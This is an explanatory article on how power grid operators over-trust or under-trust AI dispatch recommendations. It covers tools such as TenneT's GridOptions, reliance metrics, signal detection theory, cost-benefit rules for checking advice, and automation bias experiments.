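# Over-trust and under-trust of AI advice among power grid operators, and how displays and drills can correct them

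## What grid operators decide and where machine advice enters

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so power stations, batteries and imports must supply almost exactly what customers draw at every moment. The company responsible for this balance on the high-voltage network is the *system operator*, such as TenneT in the Netherlands, RTE in France or PJM in a large part of the eastern United States. The people at its control desks are the *operators*. Their computers have measured the grid and raised alarms for decades. Some system operators now also give their operators software that proposes actions, such as starting a power station, discharging a battery or opening a switch. Such a proposal, which a person may accept or reject, is a *dispatch recommendation*.

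Operators can err by following bad machine advice or by rejecting good advice. Research on both mistakes is older than the tools now entering control rooms, and little of it involves grid operators.

### The work of a shift

Operators' most constant task is keeping generation equal to consumption. The frequency of the alternating current falls below its standard value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) when consumption exceeds generation, and rises above it when generation exceeds consumption. Operators correct the difference with control energy, which plant owners hold ready and sell on call. According to Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss system operator, the usual causes of an imbalance are wrong forecasts of weather or demand, power stations that change their output at short notice, and unusual flows from abroad. In the Nordic countries, operators have activated much of this reserve by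 telephone. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis based on interviews and questionnaires with operators and other control-room specialists, describes how system operators there are replacing the calls with automatic activation while the market's trading period shrinks from 60 minutes to 15.

Operators must also keep the flow through every line and transformer, and the voltage at every substation, within limits. Electricity spreads over all the paths open to it, regardless of the route in a sales contract. A line that carries too much heats up and sags until protective equipment disconnects it. Its load then moves to the neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers use the term *congestion* when planned flows would exceed the safe limit of a line or transformer.

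A grid within all its limits can still be one fault away from that kind of chain, so operators have to keep it able to survive the loss of any single component. To check this, they use *contingency analysis*, in which a computer removes one line, transformer or generator from a model of the grid, recalculates the flows, notes which equipment would be overloaded, then restores the component and tests the next. For example, two identical parallel lines might each be carrying 65 megawatts, with a safe limit of 100 each. If one fails, the other must carry 130. The operator therefore has to reduce their combined load to 100 before a failure, or have a remedy ready that works fast enough after one. Engineers call the intact grid N-0 and the grid with one component missing N-1.

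To fix a problem on the grid, operators can switch lines to reroute power, change the output of power stations (*redispatch*), use batteries, or cut consumption by a few per cent. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work at RTE, describe how operators there choose among these options in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. The operators are highly trained engineers who look for solutions mostly by hand, use experience to decide which are worth trying, and test their choice in a simulator before they act. The paper sets out design principles and reports no experiment, but it gives an insider's account of the desk, which has dozens of screens, many alarms, and very little software that suggests an action. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US laboratory NLR, describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour at bad moments.

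### One congestion problem, from evening to afternoon

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, follows a case through TenneT's control room. The case involves a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and developers want to build solar parks, so power now flows in patterns that are new to the operators.

The work starts the evening before. Operators take the forecasts of generation and demand for the next day and check each time step, with the grid intact and with each component missing. On the example day their preferred arrangement fails the check for a good number of hours. In that arrangement all busbar couplers stay closed. (A busbar is the heavy conductor in a substation to which the lines connect. A coupler is the switch that joins two busbars, and opening it splits the lines into separate groups and pushes power onto other routes.)

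Choosing which couplers to open is hard because the region has nine controllable substations. If each had only two possible arrangements, there would be 512 versions of the grid to test for every time step and every possible fault, and each has several. TenneT's GridOptions software searches these options and gives the operator several finished plans. There is time for this in the evening, and the GridOptions paper treats a wait of about an hour as acceptable. One plan for the example day switches two substations in the morning and clears the overloads in all but one time step. Before choosing it, the operator can open the results for eight o'clock, see how each single fault would change the flows, and check the new switch positions at each substation.

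During the day, operators at RTE work with forecasts in five-minute steps that reach a few hours ahead, according to Marot and colleagues. How long they can wait before acting depends on the remedy. Suppose the remaining overload is expected at two in the afternoon. Switching is quick, so an operator who plans to switch can wait to see how the day develops. A power station may need some hours to start. If it needs three, the operator has to order the start by eleven, based on a forecast that may turn out to be wrong. If a line fails, the operator may have only minutes to act. The exact time depends on the equipment, its load before the failure and local rules.

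The same operator may have an hour to examine a recommendation in the evening and hardly any time the next afternoon. Faster computers only partly help. In April 2026 DataCentreNews UK reported on ReFlow, a system TenneT uses to run its security calculations in parallel. This shortens the wait for an answer, but the operator still needs as long as before to read and understand it.

### Where the advice comes from

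The oldest kind of advice ranks actions by price. Plant owners submit offers, and an optimiser looks for the cheapest way to meet demand. It minimises c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …, where each plant has output p and price c, while keeping total output equal to demand and every line within its limit, both in the intact grid and after any single fault. These optimisers are in routine use. Their advice reflects only what someone has entered into the model, which may leave out a plant's slow response or a storm close to a line. Operators can depart from the price order for such reasons, as those in Great Britain sometimes do.

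Swissgrid has gone furthest in using such a tool. Its Optimizer predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need and picks the cheapest offers. At first it only gave advice, and the operators, who had activated control energy for decades, hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company let the software activate the energy by itself, with operators checking the results at regular intervals. This account is Swissgrid's own and includes no figures for savings or errors. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2023) describes control-room staff in general as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools.

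GridOptions is also in live use. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. This is partly a developer's claim, since Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote the paper. The label "AI" may also mislead, because the first version searches and optimises, and its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. They deployed it with a fixed shortlist of switching plans, to be revised perhaps once a month, because a fresh set every day would have taken too long to compute and too much effort to understand.

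A machine-learning recommender in the stricter sense learns from examples or trial and error which action suits which state of the grid. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, trained one on a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, where the software could act every five minutes. They then ran it on about 245 simulated days with congestion. Redispatch alone left 0.68 per cent of the overload that would have built up if nobody had acted. A mixture of switching and redispatch left 0.39 per cent and needed about a fifth as much redispatch. These figures are impressive, but they come from a simulator, and the researchers think use in a real control room is still a long way off.

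Three years later that distance has shrunk somewhat. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, compared the available software for optimising switching and found that a handful of transmission system operators were in the early stages of introducing machine learning. It found no product that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale, and it judged the user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. DataCentreNews UK lists "machine learning-led topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion. Elsewhere the work is still research. The German project behind *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* benchmarks its models against a solver that 50Hertz and TenneT developed, and ultimately aims to build a recommender for control rooms.

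Language-model assistants, the newest kind of advisory tool, work on text, and the best-documented trial deals with maintenance requests, not switching. The California ISO receives many requests to take lines and plants out of service for maintenance, and its staff must verify each one. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot, due to reach users by the end of 2025, in which an assistant named Genie looks for anomalies in the requests and recommends next steps from established procedures and earlier cases. Genie retrieves the relevant documents before it answers and cites them, which reduces the risk that it invents something. In an example from Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, an operator has 200 outages to evaluate, and the software picks out the three documents that matter most and the paragraphs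 to read in them. Operators still make the final decisions.

Other language-model projects are still in laboratories. NREL (now NLR) built eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with grid simulations. NREL called its report the first research on using such models for control-room decisions. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* (July 2026), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to use the laboratory's own operations centre to test systems that combine language models with knowledge of grid physics.

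The industry knows that it lacks agreed ways to judge AI advice. In August 2026, T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reported that more than 25 organisations, including PJM, had joined a project to write a common risk framework. PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its own work in mid-October (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, finds inadequate human oversight and gaps between what benchmarks test and what operations demand, in power systems as in other fields.

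### What can go wrong between operator and advice

The Dutch example also helps define the terms used here. The operator's screen shows a plan to open couplers at two substations at seven in the morning.

*Trust* is the operator's belief that the plan will help. *Reliance* is what the operator does, whether that is carrying out the plan or leaving the grid alone because the software has raised no alarm. The two often differ. An operator who doubts the plan may accept it because there is no time to check it, and one who trusts the software may reject the plan because a maintenance crew is working in the substation. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how good the advice is in the current situation. For example, an operator with calibrated trust would trust a plan that depends on a solar forecast more under a steady clear sky than under broken cloud.

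*Automation bias* means giving machine advice more weight than the evidence warrants. If the morning fog lifts early and the meters show far more solar power than the plan assumed, the plan may be wrong for the new conditions. An operator who follows a wrong plan and opens the couplers anyway makes a *commission error*. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not report it. If someone forgot to enter a line outage in the grid model, the contingency analysis will not list the resulting overload, and an operator who checks nothing else will miss it. *Complacency*, the habit behind many such misses, means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. An operator who opened the detailed N-1 results for every plan in January and opens none by June may have become complacent, or may have learned, correctly, that the plans are sound.

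*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the machine err. For example, an operator who sees one of the machine's switching plans fail on Monday might spend the rest of the week paying power stations to change their output, although the machine's other plans would have worked at almost no cost.

These terms mix judgements about outcomes with judgements about reasoning. If an operator checks all the available information, finds nothing wrong and carries out a plan that fails, they have made a commission error without showing automation bias. An operator who accepts a plan despite contrary evidence on the screen shows the bias even if the plan is good. Rejecting a recommendation counts as aversion only if the advice was better than the operator's own choice, which an acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

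### Why trust is hard to calibrate in a control room

People usually learn how far to trust a source by watching it succeed and fail, but control room operators see few failures. Neither Swissgrid nor Viebahn and colleagues publish a rate of wrong recommendations, though a tool that often gave dangerous advice would be unlikely to stay in service. When errors are rare, operators learn slowly from experience. After seeing one good plan a day for 100 days in a row, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, assuming that errors occur at random.

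Fuxjäger and colleagues took switching plans that their software had made for one forecast and replayed them with wind that was 10 per cent higher or lower everywhere, or 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share did far worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous, and such actions were much more common than under the original forecast. If real tools behave the same way, operators can learn little from a run of quiet days about how good the advice will be when the forecast fails.

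Even afterwards, the operator may not learn whether the advice was right, because most preparations guard against a fault that does not happen that day. If the operator opens the couplers and no line fails, the day would also have ended well with them closed. A simulator can replay the day with the measured flows and show which plan left more margin, but someone has to run it and pass on the result. Viebahn and colleagues list such a check against real-time data as a possible extension of GridOptions.

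Marot and colleagues insist that operators remain responsible for the grid and must be able to explain their decisions, and the California ISO also leaves the final decision to its operators. But operators may lack the records they need to explain decisions that involved AI. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Operators also face unequal consequences for the two mistakes they can make with AI advice. They may have to explain a blackout if they accept a bad switching plan, whereas rejecting a good one and paying for redispatch adds to an already large bill, and perhaps nobody will ask about the extra cost.

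## Measuring whether advice is followed when it should be

A system operator that introduces a recommendation tool can easily measure how often its staff accept the recommendations, because the software can log every click. But the acceptance rate is a very poor measure of whether they use the tool well. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and two of its staff, Anna and Ben, each accept 80.

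| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 90) | 80 | 72 |
| Right plans rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong plans accepted (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |

Anna rejects every wrong plan, but also one in nine of the right ones. Ben accepts 80 per cent of the right plans and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, he would do just as well by rejecting a fifth of the plans at random without reading them. If managers set a target of 95 per cent acceptance, Anna could meet it only by accepting at least five of the wrong plans.

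So anyone counting acceptances first has to sort the plans into right and wrong by replaying them against the measured flows. Researchers have developed several ways to do the counting and tested them on online workers, students and some specialists such as doctors. The evidence below doesn't come from grid control rooms.

### What the operator would have done without the advice

Even the full table leaves out whether the advice changed anything. Ben may have accepted many of the 72 right plans because he had the same idea himself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and for a final answer afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

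- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both measures range from 0 to 100 per cent. They exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or their own judgement.

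A third operator, Carla, writes down her own plan before opening each of the tool's 100 recommendations. Her plan was wrong in 30 of the 90 cases where the tool was right, and she switches to the tool's recommendation in 20 of those 30, so her relative AI reliance is 67 per cent. Her plan was right in 6 of the 10 cases where the tool was wrong, and she keeps it in 3 of those 6, so her relative self-reliance is 50 per cent. Low relative AI reliance points to under-reliance and low relative self-reliance points to over-reliance, so Carla shows some of both.

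Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online workers who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The researchers chose the reviews so that the software was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the software's answer switched to right advice in 30 per cent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72 per cent. Those who also saw which words had influenced the software switched in 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and resisted wrong advice in 69 per cent, about as often as the first group.

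A remedy can also raise one of the two figures and lower the other, which a single combined score would not show. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they did not. But people who saw examples also kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

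The method has drawbacks. Someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the rate of switching in their experiment. Writing down a plan first takes time, which operators could find in a simulator or on the evening shift, but hardly in the minutes after a line fails. The measures also require each case to have one right answer, but several switching plans may clear the same overload, so a grid version would have to define "right" by a limit on flows or cost. Researchers haven't settled on one standard either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little work on whether they are valid across different fields.

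### Better judgement or just more caution

If an operator rejects more of the AI's wrong plans after a training course, the operator may have learned to recognise wrong plans or may simply be rejecting more plans overall. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint stimuli, distinguishes between these explanations.

An operator's doubt about each plan can be modeled as a number. Wrong plans raise more doubt on average, but the ranges overlap, since some right plans look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *Sensitivity* is the average doubt about wrong plans minus the average doubt about right ones, in standard deviations. The operator rejects every plan that raises more doubt than a certain amount, called the *response threshold*.

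Doubt can't be observed directly, but both quantities can be estimated from decisions. Let H be the share of wrong plans that the operator rejects and F the share of right plans that the operator rejects. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about +1, 16 per cent about −1). A high threshold means that the operator is reluctant to reject anything.

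Ben rejects 20 per cent of the wrong plans and 20 per cent of the right ones, so his sensitivity is zero. Anna rejects all the wrong plans, so the formula gives her infinite sensitivity, but only because she was judged on just ten of them. A common correction counts her as catching 9.5 of the 10, which puts her sensitivity at about 2.9. With so few wrong plans per person, luck can change all these figures a good deal, which is a general problem in trials with small groups.

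Suppose an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5 catches 5 of the 10 wrong plans and turns down 6 of the 90 right ones. After a stern memo about vigilance, she lowers her threshold for rejecting a plan. She now catches about 8 of the wrong plans but also turns down about 20 of the right ones. Her sensitivity is still 1.5, so she is more suspicious but no better at telling wrong plans from right ones. The system operator may still want this change if wrong plans do enough harm.

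*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee the outputs of AI systems. The theory helps to interpret a recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice. This pattern fits a lower threshold for accepting advice, which can raise the overall score if most of the advice is right, even when people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

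### When a check is worth its cost

An operator who moves the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the operator needs to gather more evidence, for example by opening the detailed results of the contingency analysis or phoning a substation. That takes time, so it makes no sense to check everything to the same depth.

The basic rule needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if a wrong recommendation goes ahead, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the operator pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the plan is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check pays if the second amount is smaller than the first:

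c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Subtracting the term with (1 − d) from both sides leaves

p × d × L > c

In words, check when the loss that the check can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost.

Suppose that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, a wrong plan costs £200,000 and a check costs £500 in staff time and delay. (These numbers are invented.) The check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × £200,000 = £3,200, so the operator should do it. If the error rate is only 0.1 per cent, the expected saving falls to £160, less than the cost of the check, so an operator who carries out the plan unchecked is making the right choice rather than being complacent.

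A possible blackout makes the check worthwhile again. With a loss of £100 million and the same error rate of 0.1 per cent, the check is worth £80,000. That figure is somewhat too high, because few wrong plans would cause a blackout. But if only one wrong plan in a hundred did, the check would still prevent an expected loss of £800 from blackouts alone. So it makes sense to sort recommendations by the worst harm they could cause. A proposal to discharge one battery slightly early can be accepted unchecked more readily than one to reconfigure a substation feeding a city.

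Of the four numbers, p is the hardest to find. With the £200,000 loss, a check costs more than it saves on average when p falls below about 0.3 per cent, or one plan in 320. At one plan a day, an operator would need more than two and a half years of error-free plans to be 95 per cent confident that p is that low. Few operators will have such a record for a new tool, and software updates may make the old record obsolete, so checking is the sensible default until they do.

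The value of p also varies from day to day, and it is higher when the wind forecast has gone wrong. A low-confidence warning on a plan helps if the operator can tell from it that p has risen past the break-even point. The cost c changes too, since a few minutes' delay while a line is overheating could mean losing the line.

The rule also assumes that a check never leads the operator to reject a good plan. If checks lead the operator to reject 5 per cent of good plans, and each rejection costs £10,000 in unnecessary redispatch, the average cost of a check rises by about £490. In the first example the check is still worthwhile, with a benefit of £3,200 against a cost of £990, but checking a less dangerous plan might not be.

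The detection rate d depends heavily on where the check gets its data. If a line outage is missing from the tool's grid model, a simulator that uses the same model will pass the plan, so d is close to zero for that error. A call to the substation crew might catch the error in a minute.

### The pair against the better of the two

A company deciding whether to buy an AI advice tool, or whether to keep an operator in the loop, needs to know how well the operator and the tool perform together. It can compare operators who have the tool with operators who don't, but a harder test is to compare the pair with whichever does better alone, the operator or the tool.

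Carla would have been right in 66 of the 100 cases on her own, and the software alone was right in 90. Together they were right in 83, which is better than Carla alone but worse than the software alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a pair beats the software only if the person rightly resists more wrong recommendations than the number of right ones she rejects. Carla rightly resisted 3 wrong recommendations but rejected 10 right ones. She could improve the result by switching more readily when she is wrong, resisting more firmly when she is right, or both.

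Real pairs of a person and an aid also often score between the two benchmarks. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones by the length of bars on a screen. Alone, the students had a sensitivity of 1.8. Half of them then worked with an aid whose sensitivity was 2.6. They reached only 2.0, or 2.5 if the screen told them after each decision whether they had been right, so they would have done better by always following the aid. The other half had an aid with a sensitivity of about 1, clearly worse than their own, and fell to 1.6. The students gave too little weight to good advice and too much to poor advice. The researchers suspect that people treat the task as teamwork and feel that both partners should contribute. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting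 detection of hostile intentions*, describe a result between the two benchmarks as typical of research on automated aids. Their own online participants searched for a hostile ship on a simulated radar screen, and they also improved with a good aid but fell short of the best possible result.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

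The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If that holds in control rooms, an experienced operator may greatly improve the results of a mediocre switching tool but worsen those of an excellent one.

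Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its advice and having it display its confidence, made no significant difference to how well pairs performed in these experiments. These results are averages over very different tasks and designs, so a particular display may still help or harm. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that adding reasons or percentages to a screen will by itself improve decisions.

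Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the disadvantage disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, but an update by the same team suggests that this was not the start of a trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported on 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

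In the update, unlike the original, studies in which the AI explained itself show larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call such comparisons exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also leaves out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so for grid operators it is more relevant to language-model assistants such as the California ISO's Genie than to an optimiser that ranks switching plans.

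Experts don't always perform better with AI advice either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study of radiologists whose average performance did not improve when they received AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan, though the two overlapped. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that the success of a person and a machine working together depends on how much their errors coincide, and finds that current models rarely meet the conditions for a joint gain on real forecasting problems. An operator and a tool that both rely on the same wind forecast will tend to be wrong at the same times.

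Most of these experiments count every error alike, so they can't settle whether a grid should keep a person at the desk. Anna made ten mistakes, all of them rejections of good plans. An operator who accepted everything would also have made ten, all of them wrong plans carried out. If a needless rejection costs £10,000 and a wrong plan costs £200,000, Anna's mistakes cost £100,000 and the other operator's cost £2 million. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average. They suggest scores that weight each kind of error by how serious it is. A system operator could set those weights using its own redispatch bills and outage estimates.

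### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Asking operators how much they trust a tool is easier than any of these measurements, and many studies do it, but the answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on the AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed it, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students rated their trust after practising with the aid, and these ratings correlated at 0.31 with how far they later followed its "pass" signals but showed no significant correlation with how far they followed its "sort out" signals.

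Behaviour can also change when trust ratings do not. Students who were told whether each decision had been right followed the aid more, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who weren't told. The online workers who saw highlighted words switched to right advice more often, but their trust ratings were practically the same as everyone else's (4.4 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale). If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded in both cases that the change to the screen had no effect.

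Whether people follow advice depends on more than trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people took advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Trust also doesn't guarantee use. A survey could have found that Swissgrid's operators trusted the Optimizer without revealing that it took them too long to use.

The timing and wording of the questions also matter. One widely used questionnaire has 12 items about the system as a whole. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of flight decisions in bad weather, participants filled it in once, at the end. A score collected this way averages over calm and stormy days, but operators have to decide about one plan at a time. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that people use advice better. In the hotel experiment, participants who trusted the software more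 followed more of its right advice and also more of its wrong advice.

Asking operators about the specific plan on the screen comes closer to measuring calibrated trust. The flight study also collected a confidence rating for each decision and used it as a proxy for trust. In a grid simulator, operators could estimate how likely each plan is to be right before deciding whether to follow it. If Anna's estimates average 90 per cent for the right plans and 40 per cent for the wrong ones, her trust follows the quality of the advice. If Ben's average 85 per cent for both, he would look like a satisfied user in a survey but would still carry out most of the wrong plans.

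## How over-reliance develops and what it does to the grid

Operators usually stop checking a tool gradually, dropping one check and then another, each time for a sensible reason.

Suppose an operator gets a new tool that proposes switching plans. For the first few weeks she opens the detailed results for every plan, compares the assumed flows with the meters, and phones a substation when something looks odd. The plans turn out to be right. Meanwhile alarms come in, a power station reports a delayed start, and a maintenance crew wants permission to work on a line. A full check takes ten minutes that she could spend on these jobs, so she stops phoning, then stops comparing the meters, and after some months reads only the summary. Nothing goes wrong, because the plans are still right, and the rest of her work goes better. When the tool then makes a mistake, she carries out the harmful action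 it proposes or doesn't look for the overload it failed to report.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe over-reliance as a self-reinforcing loop. Good advice raises trust, and people who trust the advice check it less. As long as the advice stays good, skipping a check saves effort and does no harm, which encourages them to skip the next one. Failures start the opposite loop, in which trust falls and checking increases, but a very reliable tool seldom fails, so this correction is rare.

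Some of the checks the operator drops may not have been worth the time. But she will find it hard to tell when she starts checking too little, because her days will look the same to her before and after.

### Not looking, not noticing and not believing

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately, the first mostly in people who monitor a machine and the second in people who take its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two problems overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone didn't remove complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. The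 strength of these effects depends on the person, the situation and the machine together.

In this account, an operator often follows a bad plan because she didn't give the evidence her full attention, not because she weighed it badly. Suppose a plan assumes heavy cloud while the solar meters show bright sunshine. The operator may never open the meter readings, may open them but fail to take in the number, or may read the number correctly and decide that the meter is faulty. She follows the bad plan in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Putting the meter reading next to the plan would help an operator who never opens it, but would do little for one who has seen the reading and doesn't believe it.

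### Students with an aid that was usually right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on omission and commission errors in 1999, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a very simplified aircraft on a computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, but they also had to respond to 100 events by pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

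| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions on average, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions. The aid still improved their overall score because it prevented many small lapses, but it caused errors on the few events where it failed. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how serious the remaining errors are, which the experiment did not try to represent.

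The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. So people can rely on a machine too much while underrating it, which is another reason to be careful with trust questionnaires. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. That attitude correlated at 0.44 with missing events and at 0.66 with following wrong instructions. But the students answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour.

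Control rooms often have more than one person on duty, but a colleague may not catch such errors. Skitka tested another 144 students, some flying alone and others in pairs, and found that the second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid also made no measurable difference. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve while monitoring, and a second operator in a control room usually has competing work too.

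### What people had checked before they went wrong

The task that Manzey and colleagues used in 2012 is closer to grid operation than Skitka's experiments, in which students only had to press buttons. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when a fault occurred, the students had to find the cause among nine possibilities, order the right repair and keep oxygen and pressure stable until it was finished. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to a signal on the screen.

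Fourteen students worked without help. The others had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and for some of them it also listed the necessary actions or carried them out after a click. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which ones each student had looked at. They warned the students who had the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

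The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, during which the students opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they strictly needed. They became less thorough only with readings that were useful but not necessary, which looks more like efficiency than neglect. However, they skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 per cent of these steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which required trying something out in the system. The students whose aid would also carry out the repair were the most likely to skip the extra work.

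Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted it, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their normal pace.

This suggested that some of them had looked without taking anything in, so Manzey and colleagues tested the idea on 88 new students. They stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student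 knew about all the contradictory readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

Eleven people is a small number, but the result supports the attention account. It also means that a log of which screens an operator opened is weak evidence that the operator checked a plan. However, deliberate discounting may be more common in a grid control room than in this experiment, because operators often have a plausible reason to doubt a meter, while the readings in the simulation unmistakably contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

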